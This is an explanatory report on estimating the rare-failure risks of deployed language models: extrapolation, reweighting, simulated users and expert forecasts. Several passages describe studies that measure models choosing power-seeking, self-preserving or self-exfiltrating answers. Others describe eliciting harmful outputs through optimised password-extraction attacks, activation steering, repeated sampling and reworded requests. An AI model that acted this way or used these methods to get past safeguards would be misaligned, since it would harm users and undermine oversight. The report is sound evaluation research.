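The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three known types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with training.

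With invented numbers, a line that rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in queries gives:

| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

A test of 1,000 queries can measure the first two rows, and the others are extrapolated from the line. No query in the test came close to producing the failure regularly, but the forecast is that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include one that produces it about a fifth of the time.

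The researchers tested the method on misuse and misaligned actions. For misuse, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or of a key word in it. For misaligned actions, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts, then gave the same model two-choice questions under each prompt. They measured how likely it was to choose the answer that was power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating (copying itself or important data elsewhere). They fitted the line to samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and mostly forecast "deployments" of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from the same pool. The baseline was a normal curve fitted to all the scores.

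| Forecast | Typical error, fitted line | Typical error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | factor of 47 | 235 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned answers: highest probability | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned answers: share of prompts above 50% | 11 | 12,500 |

These factors are converted from the paper's average errors, which are in powers of ten. The line clearly beats the baseline, but a typical error of a factor of 47 is still large. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts for the highest misuse probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, which matters because a forecast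 that is too low gives false reassurance.

The forecasts were more accurate in the most realistic experiment, in which the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts of the highest probability were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for reusing the highest probability seen in the test sample. This experiment covered only 10,000 queries and extrapolated by a factor of at most 100. Even the longest extrapolations in the paper cover a factor of about 1,000, while a chatbot may handle billions of queries.

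### A check on real prompts

All the queries in that study came from language models. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tried the same forecast on 85,601 real prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic. The risk score was the probability that a model's reply starts with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the predicted one.

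Those figures come from fitting the line to a sample of only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used. With 5,000 prompts, the forecasts for four of five WildChat scores were too high on average. For one of those four, a similar offensive-word score, the forecast had been too low with 1,000 prompts. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on the score and the sample size, so a developer can't correct it with a fixed safety margin.

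Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to several causes. Ten scores are a small and noisy sample, and the usual way of ranking them tends to push the forecast up. The true tail may also bend away from the line. The most dangerous case is a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test sample. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were computer-optimised attacks. At that rate, a sample of 44 independent draws has an 87% chance of containing no such attacks, and a sample of 891 has a 6% chance. If the sample contains none, a line fitted to it provides no information about the attacks.

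The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its highest risk scores follow the line more closely. This cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in the password experiment. Gentler fine-tuning, which barely changed the model, cut the error 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts.

### Oversampling and reweighting

Testers can also make failures more frequent in the test and correct for this afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling, or stratified sampling when the tester fixes how many cases to take from each group. Each test case gets a weight $w$, the share of real use that its kind of context makes up divided by that kind's share of the test. If $f$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate over $n$ cases is

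$$\frac{w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \cdots + w_n f_n}{n}.$$

Suppose the coding agent can reach a live customer database in 1% of sessions, and that it wrongly deletes data in 1 of every 1,000 of these sessions and almost never in the others. A representative test of 10,000 sessions would include 100 with database access and on average 0.1 deletions. If the tester instead runs 5,000 sessions with access and 5,000 without, they would expect 5 deletions. Each session with access gets a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, and each session without gets $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$. Five deletions then give an estimated rate of $5 \times 0.02 / 10{,}000$, or 1 in 100,000, which is the true rate.

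This estimate can be far off if the tester misjudges which sessions are risky. A single deletion in a session without access would have a weight of 1.98 and raise the estimate from 1 to about 21 per 100,000. Even with no deletions in 5,000 such sessions, the tester can't rule out an overall rate of 59 per 100,000.

The weights also account for human behaviour. If users start giving the agent database access in 3% of sessions, the tester can change the weights and get a new estimate of 3 per 100,000 without running more tests. This works only for contexts that the test included. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the extreme example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

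*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was an early application of importance sampling to language models, and it searched for inputs more likely to produce a chosen output. Kim and colleagues used importance sampling on school mathematics problems whose names and numbers could be swapped. Failures clustered heavily, and in one problem 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Learning to sample such cases more often cut the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156.

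Testers can also keep the prompt fixed and alter the model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. To correct for this, they weight each answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. For probabilities around 1 in 10,000, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

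In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by training the altered model to produce the event. They chose simple events, such as certain words appearing in the output, so that they could calculate the true probabilities separately. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of repeated estimates, each using 128 samples, were within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. The method can fail badly if the altered model finds only some of the ways in which the original can go wrong. Most estimates are then too low, and an occasional sample with a very large weight makes one far too high.

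Another approach splits a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those a very long one, and 10% of those an extreme one, then 1 in 1,000 prompts produces an extreme answer. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this with as few as 200 queries to a model. But they generate the prompts from random numbers, and they warn readers to treat the results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

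None of these studies compared an extrapolated or reweighted estimate with what happened after a release. Schwarzer and Niekum came closest by using real prompts, but their deployments were random subsets of old data. Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against later traffic, but they counted failures directly and left reweighting for future work.

### When users try again

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries are independent draws from one distribution and that attackers don't adapt. Real users may retry after a refusal, copy a prompt that worked for someone else, or stop after a bad result.

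The effect of a retry depends on how the failures are spread over prompts. If a user sends the same prompt $r$ times in fresh conversations, the chance of meeting the failure at least once, averaged over prompts, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p(x))^r\right].$$

Each row below has the same failure rate per response, 1 in 1,000:

| How failures are spread | Chance in one try | Chance in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
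| Every prompt fails 1 time in 1,000 | 0.10% | 1.00% |
| 1 prompt in 100 fails 1 time in 10 | 0.10% | 0.65% |
| 1 prompt in 1,000 always fails | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Ten tries can thus multiply a user's risk by ten or leave it unchanged. We can distinguish these cases using elicitation probabilities, but not using a test that takes one response per prompt. Methods that estimate these probabilities can therefore account for simple repetition if we know how often people retry, which none of these studies measured.

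Angell and colleagues show that repeating a request can make at least one harmful answer much more likely. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it wrote its single most likely response. With 10,000 random samples per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. Few people would ask that often by hand, but a script could. Repetition also adds risk in harmless tasks, because each time a developer tells an agent to start over, the agent has another chance to delete something it shouldn't.

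When users retry a request, they often reword it. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the same model was 1.4 in 10 million with the original wording, but 1.4 in 1,000 with the riskiest of 25 innocent-looking rewrites. Over a thousand tries, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 0.014% with the original wording and 75% with that rewrite. A forecast can account for rewording if the test sample contains rewrites in realistic proportions. Angell and colleagues forecast the highest risk among unseen queries quite accurately, but they split rewrites of the same 309 requests at random between test and deployment. Most of the "unseen" queries were therefore rewordings of requests already in the test, which made the forecast easier.

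Copying breaks the assumption of independence more thoroughly. In the invented example above, the most effective of 100,000 queries works 19% of the time. If 1,000 people paste it into a chatbot, they get about 190 harmful answers, but if queries were drawn independently, that prompt would turn up only about once. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability still indicates how well the best prompt will work, but it can't predict how many people will share that prompt.

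When people stop after a bad result, a forecast that treats each use as an independent draw overstates the number of failures. Their reaction doesn't change the chance of at least one failure, because they have nothing to react to before the first one, unless near misses have already put them off. Ignoring the reaction therefore does little harm when forecasting catastrophic failures, where the first one matters most, but it could make a forecast of frequent minor failures much too high.

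Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probabilities during deployment and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. This would detect copying and rewording only after release, once they have begun. Angell and colleagues propose adding a simulated user to cover conversations in which the user responds to each answer. The same simulated user would talk to the original and the altered model, so the weights would still depend only on the two models' answers. They haven't tested this, and errors in how the simulated user retries or gives up would carry over into the estimate.

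## Simulated users compared with real people

Replaying old conversations doesn't show how users would react to the new model's replies. Testers can fill this gap with a *simulated user*, a language model instructed or trained to act as a human user. Several research groups have given the same tasks to simulated users and real people, so we can see how large the simulators' errors are.

### How a simulated user works

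The tester first writes an instruction that gives the simulator a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and the facts the user is supposed to know. The instruction often includes a persona, a short description of the user's character or background. The simulator writes an opening message, then takes turns with the system under test until the simulator gives a stop signal or the conversation reaches a set length. A program or another language model then scores the result.

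In τ-bench, a customer-service test for AI agents, the agent can look up and change records in a shop's or airline's database and has to follow company policy. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the state the task requires. The agent scores 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't.

*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses more elaborate simulated users to test how well models explain to patients what to do after leaving hospital. Each of its 320 simulated patients combines a medical history from real hospital records with a personality (anxious or distrustful, for example), a level of education, a level of health literacy and a good or bad memory. A second model checks for out-of-character messages and corrects the patient model. After the conversation, the testers remove the diagnosis and treatment from the simulated patient's instructions, because it could otherwise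 answer correctly without having learned anything from the conversation. They then ask it six questions about its care. The best of eight models scored 0.72 out of 1.

Developers often use simulated users because testing with real people is slow and expensive. They can run the same simulated customer against every candidate model, repeat the test after each change, and avoid giving real people bad advice from an untested system. Jang and colleagues offer their benchmark only as a screening step before tests with humans.

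Testers usually check whether a simulated user seems realistic. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), five experts rated six candidate simulators without knowing which was which, and the developers chose Claude Sonnet 5 based on those ratings. Jang and colleagues had two physicians talk to 48 of their simulated patients. But a simulated patient who sounds convincing may still understand advice better than a real one would, so a forecaster also needs to compare outcomes between simulated and real users.

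How accurate simulated users need to be depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to know how many patients will understand their instructions needs simulated patients to understand them as often as real patients do, on average. Someone looking for a system's weaknesses needs simulated users to struggle with the same tasks as people. A developer choosing between two models only needs the simulation to rank them correctly, even if its average scores are too high.

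### A medical trial with real and simulated patients

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*, shows how much people can change the outcome. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they would do about it.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own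 knowledge. Each group provided 600 responses.

Using the models didn't help people choose the right course of action. All four groups chose it about equally often, 43% of the time overall. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the groups that used the models. But when the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models' answers included a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average.

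| Share that include a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversations with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Users' final answers | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Accuracy falls partly because users don't tell the model enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message contained only some of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also sensitive to small differences in wording. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

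Even more is lost after the model makes a good suggestion. A relevant condition came up in about two thirds of conversations but in only about half as many final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with language models, which they told to act as patients and consult the same three systems. They ran 300 of these conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, at least 26 percentage points more often than real people did. This was much closer than testing the models alone, which overstated people's success by at least 60 points. For the course of action, simulation was no better than testing the models alone.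 The simulated patients were right 57.3% of the time and the models alone 56.3%, while no group of people using a model did better than 44.2%.

The simulated patients also struggled with different scenarios than real people did. For each system, the researchers fitted a line that predicts real users' accuracy on a scenario from simulated users' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated users is also 10 points easier for people, and a slope of 0 would mean that the simulation doesn't help predict which scenarios people find hard. The slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, and between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action. Each line is based on only ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide (up to ±0.51) and a weak relationship is possible, but all six intervals exclude a slope of 1.

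One reason is that the simulated patients hardly varied. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and system, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. The researchers added this experiment after registering the trial, and a more careful simulation might do better.

All three systems date from 2024, and the participants used them between August and October that year. Newer models might ask better questions and explain their suggestions more clearly. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether people would benefit or the gap would widen. We therefore can't infer from the trial how large the gap is today.

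### Real customers in τ-bench

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customers across all 165 τ-bench customer-service tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They covered every task three times, with different groups of people, and then repeated the tasks with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

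To measure how closely a simulator resembles people, Zhou and colleagues built the User-Sim Index, or USI:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}.$$

The first four terms compare how the two kinds of customer write and behave. Each is an average over several simple measures, such as words per message. If a measure has the value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

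$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H},$$

which is 100 if the two are equal. *Eval* measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. *ECE*, the expected calibration error, compares the agent's success rates. The researchers sort the tasks into groups by difficulty and calculate

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b w_b\,\big|\,p_{\text{sim}}(b) - p_{\text{human}}(b)\,\big|,$$

where $w_b$ is the share of tasks in group $b$, and $p_{\text{sim}}(b)$ and $p_{\text{human}}(b)$ are the agent's success rates in that group with simulated and real customers.

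The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared one group of participants with another.

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| How they give information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification and uncertainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Task outcomes, 100 × (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 |
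| USI | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Outcomes account for only 0.6 points of the 16.7-point gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, while style and ratings account for about 11. The outcome term is therefore more useful than the total gap for forecasting only the agent's success rate. The simulated success rate was still off by about 12 percentage points in a typical difficulty group (an ECE of 0.119), compared with a difference of about 8 between two groups of people.

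The ratings are a more serious problem for forecasting satisfaction. Compared with people, GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher by 18% of the scale on overall performance and by 55% on resemblance to a human. τ-bench's own score doesn't measure satisfaction either, so even a simulator that predicted that score perfectly would be a poor guide to whether customers think they got what they wanted. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those that scored 1 to be partly successful at best. Known mistakes in the benchmark may explain some of this disagreement.

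### Reconciling the direction of the bias

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a less consistent bias. They first ran all 115 of τ-bench's shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the agent, changing only the model that simulated the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between tests could easily mistake the 8.9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

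To select tasks for the comparison with people, the researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then took three tasks from each of the six possible success rates (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%), for a total of 18. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of these tasks.

With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and in 39.0% of those where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulation. The simulation therefore underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. In the younger groups, which the researchers compared across dialects and countries, it also overestimated success on the easiest tasks.

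This fits Zhou and colleagues' findings. Because Seshadri and colleagues took the same number of tasks from each level, the simulated success rate in their sample is 50% by design. The rate with Americans was 45.2%, so the simulation slightly overestimated average success here too. GPT-4o succeeded in about 68% of the full set of shopping tasks with itself as the customer, so the full set contains more easy tasks. If the simulation overestimates success on easy tasks and underestimates it on hard ones, it should overestimate average success more on the full benchmark than in the balanced sample. The two studies used different agents, so the mix of tasks probably isn't the whole explanation.

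The pessimism about hard tasks may also be partly a statistical artefact. The researchers chose the tasks using the same five runs that served as the forecast, and a task can fail five times through bad luck. If all underlying success rates were equally likely beforehand, a task with no successes in five runs would have an expected success rate of 14%, which could explain nearly half of the 30.8%. For moderately difficult tasks, the same calculation gives 57% and people got 39%, so it explains little of the error there.

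The direction of the error also depends on who the users are. Seshadri and colleagues compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with the first group, close to the simulated 50%, and in 39.4% with the second. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The first group's average was close to the simulated one because errors at individual difficulty levels cancelled out. Among participants over 55, the gap in success between the two groups reached 19 points, although the second group had only 22 people of that age.

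Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. Among people aged 18 to 34, the calibration error was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria and 18.9 in India. With about 40 people per group, chance alone adds several points to each figure, because the measure counts deviations in either direction as error. A forecast based on one standard simulated customer can be about right for some customers and much too optimistic for others.

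### Why simulated users are easier to serve

Simulated users tend to give the system more information in their first message than real people do. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, broke users' goals down into separate pieces of information. Real people gave 56% of these pieces in their first message, while models prompted to act as users gave 70–77%. This difference matters a great deal if a task requires several facts. Suppose the system needs five facts and each person has an independent 80% chance of mentioning each one. Only 33% of people would then supply all five.

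In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a human customer and GPT-4o simulating that customer both tried to return an air purifier. The person gave a name and postcode, ran into an authentication error and wasn't sure which order it was, so the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three turns.

| Share of customers' messages that | People | GPT-4o as customer |
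|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| include a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The last row reflects how readily simulated customers cooperate when something goes wrong. When the agent brought up the wrong flight reservation, the person refused to confirm the change and repeated that the reservation was wrong. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised and moved on to another request. Zhou and colleagues identified such behaviour by searching for certain words in all messages, not only those that followed a mistake, so the percentages are a rough measure of how people react to errors.

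Models behave this way because developers train them to be helpful assistants. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the assistant can't answer a question and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in that role only 39% of the time and otherwise started answering the question itself. Better assistants weren't reliably better at playing users. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that, outside the GPT family, more capable models were not consistently more like people.

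Simulated users may also have more relevant knowledge than real ones. The simulated patients in the medical trial were language models, whose medical knowledge probably helped them recognise good advice. Real patients often couldn't judge the suggestions they had to choose from.

These differences affect why conversations fail, as well as how often. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people. The agent was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and 24.5% of the real ones. In the failures with real people, the user had usually misunderstood the task or left something out. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might overlook how it handles confused users.

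Asking the simulator to behave more like a person does not reliably help. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. In 50 tasks, it became less polite and gave less information up front, as intended. But it also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people, and its USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29, so the prompt made the forecast of outcomes worse. Seshadri and colleagues had more success telling their simulator to be less polite, which reduced the error for some of the groups it had represented worst.

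### Training simulators on human conversations

Researchers can train a model on human behaviour instead of describing that behaviour in a prompt. Naous and colleagues reversed the usual training of a chatbot. They took 343,951 conversations from WildChat, summarised what each user wanted, and trained a model, UserLM-8b, to predict the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far. It also learned to predict when the user would stop. UserLM-8b varies its wording about as much as people do and is much better than prompted assistants at ending a conversation at the right point.

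GPT-4o scored 57.4% on mathematics and programming tasks when UserLM-8b simulated the user, compared with 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. That is plausible, but no people attempted the same tasks, and a simulator can also lower the score by being a bad user. Zhou and colleagues found signs of this in τ-bench, where the agent succeeded less often with all four specialised simulators they tested, including UserLM-8b, than with people. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent, and its USI was only 62.0. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions.

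*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides a direct test against human outcomes. The researchers recruited people to answer 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with the help of GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. When the models answered alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama, but people who used GPT-4o were only 5 to 9 points more accurate than those who used Llama.

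Chang and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to imitate the participants, using their conversations for 60% of the questions. They tested it on the remaining 40% by having it hold whole conversations and choose an answer. The table shows how well each method predicted how people's accuracy varied from question to question, and its average error in percentage points.

| Method | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: error | Llama: correlation | Llama: error |
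|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, answers with one letter | 0.30 | 31 | 0.21 | 40 |
| AI alone, answers freely | 0.49 | 20 | 0.61 | 20 |
| Simulated user, before training | 0.41 | 19 | 0.39 | 23 |
| Simulated user, after training | 0.63 | 15 | 0.65 | 17 |

Training improved the simulator, which had mainly failed to make the mistakes people make. Before training, its results correlated less closely with people's than did those of a simple model-only test in which the AI received the question and answered freely. For Llama, its average error was also larger. After training it beat that test, though for Llama the correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.65. The apparent benefit of simulation therefore depends largely on which model-only test it is compared with.

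Chang and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, a linear formula that predicts people's accuracy with AI from their accuracy without it and the AI's accuracy alone. Its predictions had a correlation with the real results of 0.55 when people had first tried the question themselves and 0.63 when they went straight to the AI. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those in the table, because they don't come from the same test on new questions. But they suggest that asking people to answer without help may be nearly as informative as building a simulator.

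Gul and colleagues have since trained a more capable simulator, UserLM-2.0. They started from a model trained on WildChat and rewarded it for conveying all of the user's goal while fooling a classifier trained to tell real users from simulated ones. They retrained the classifier regularly because a fixed one was too easy to fool. They count a conversation as valid if it conveys at least 80% of the goal, ends properly and passes as human with at least one of three detectors. By these criteria, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations are valid, compared with 6.7% for a prompted GPT-5.6-Sol and 80.2% for real conversations.

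The remaining gap is largest for complicated tasks. When the user has seven pieces of information to convey, 13% of UserLM-2.0's conversations are valid, compared with 82% of real ones. A detector trained to recognise UserLM-2.0 gives its conversations, on average, a 9% probability of being real. These tests measure how closely simulated conversations resemble human ones, so they don't show whether UserLM-2.0 predicts human outcomes any better.

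### Forecasting reactions to a new system

ChatBench tested the simulator on new questions, but only with the same two AI systems whose conversations with people it had learned from. A developer about to release a model has no such conversations with that model, so the simulator would have to predict how people will use it without them.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) come closer to this situation in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, although they set out to study training. They used reinforcement learning to train a small assistant in conversations with simulated users. For one version, a prompted model played the user, and for another, a simulator trained on WildChat did. Then 283 people wrote blog posts, stories and personal statements with pairs of these assistants and chose the response they preferred at each turn.

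The researchers also had each assistant talk to simulators it hadn't practised with, including a second simulator trained on WildChat conversations from a different period. Judge models scored the assistants' conversations with these simulators from 0 to 100, and the scores serve as a forecast to compare with people's choices.

| Assistant | Score with prompted simulator | Score with second trained simulator | How often people preferred it to the original |
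|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Practised with prompted simulator | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Practised with trained simulator | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

In tests with the prompted simulator, both new versions showed equally large improvements. People saw no improvement in the first, and preferred the second to it 57.3% of the time. Tests with the trained simulator correctly put the second version well ahead, even though neither version had been trained with that simulator. But they also showed a 12-point gain for the first version that people didn't notice. The judge models may be partly responsible, because they also provided the rewards during training, and the assistants could have learned to give answers that those models score highly.

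This is encouraging for ranking new systems, but it covers only three versions of one small assistant, which people used only for writing. On a larger set of real requests, with other models grading the results, the assistants did better when the prompted simulator began with a real person's first message or received a persona, but not as well as with the trained simulator. Using a larger model to play the user helped only if it had been trained on human conversations.

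Predicting reactions to a much more capable model is harder, because people may trust it with larger tasks and write to it differently. Gul and colleagues point out that UserLM-2.0 was trained only on chats, so its training data has no examples of people checking an agent's work or deciding what to delegate. They consider the lack of varied data on these interactions a key obstacle to simulating agents' users.

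For now, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many systems, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the systems rank differently with real people, the developer learns that the simulator was misleading before relying on it for a release.

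## Expert predictions of what people achieve with AI help

A forecaster can ask experts how much people will achieve with a model instead of simulating users. The experts know roughly how well the model does on tests, and use their judgement to estimate its effect on people. Researchers can then check the forecast with a randomised trial. Because the trial assigns access to AI at random, a large difference in results between people with and without access almost certainly comes from the AI rather than from the kind of person who likes using it.

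Researchers collected expert forecasts for two trials of AI assistance in 2025, one with novices in a biology laboratory and one with experienced programmers. Most of the experts expected AI to help a lot, but neither trial showed a benefit that large.

### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could outscore 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as a co-author of the trial described below recalls on METR's website. If that knowledge helped untrained people do laboratory work, it might also help someone make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, run at Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology.

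The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience and worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Success meant completing all three core tasks, which four people with language models did (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%).

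Such small numbers can't rule out a real benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The group with language models also made more partial progress, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

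The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their answers. Active Site had also made its own assumptions when it planned the trial.

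| Forecast of success at all three tasks | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecast of a 27% success rate for people with language models was clearly wrong. If that had been their true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The median forecast of 12% for the other group may have missed only by chance, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9% of the time.

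Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, with biosecurity experts in between, but this comparison is noisy. Parry and colleagues found no significant difference at the 5% level between virologists and everyone else, either with language models (p = 0.065) or without (p = 0.179). The evidence that superforecasters beat the two expert groups was weaker still (p = 0.239 and 0.727). When the researchers repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time. But all 77 forecasters were predicting the same trial, so resampling them can't show whether the order would hold in another.

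Which group forecast better also depends on the question. Virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but their two medians imply that language models would make success 1.3 times as likely, almost exactly the ratio that Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis later suggested for the three core tasks (1.32). The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The interval around 1.32 runs from 0.69 to 2.35, so the trial can't show which group judged the benefit better. Still, this evidence gives little reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of how much a model adds to the risk.

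Active Site's own forecast made the trial less informative. The researchers chose a sample size that would have been ample for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the few successes they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

### Answers on a screen

Novices gained much more from models of the same generation when all the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, some with a time limit of up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5% for people with only the internet and just over 17% for people with language models, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper reports that people with language models were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure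 is a ratio of odds.

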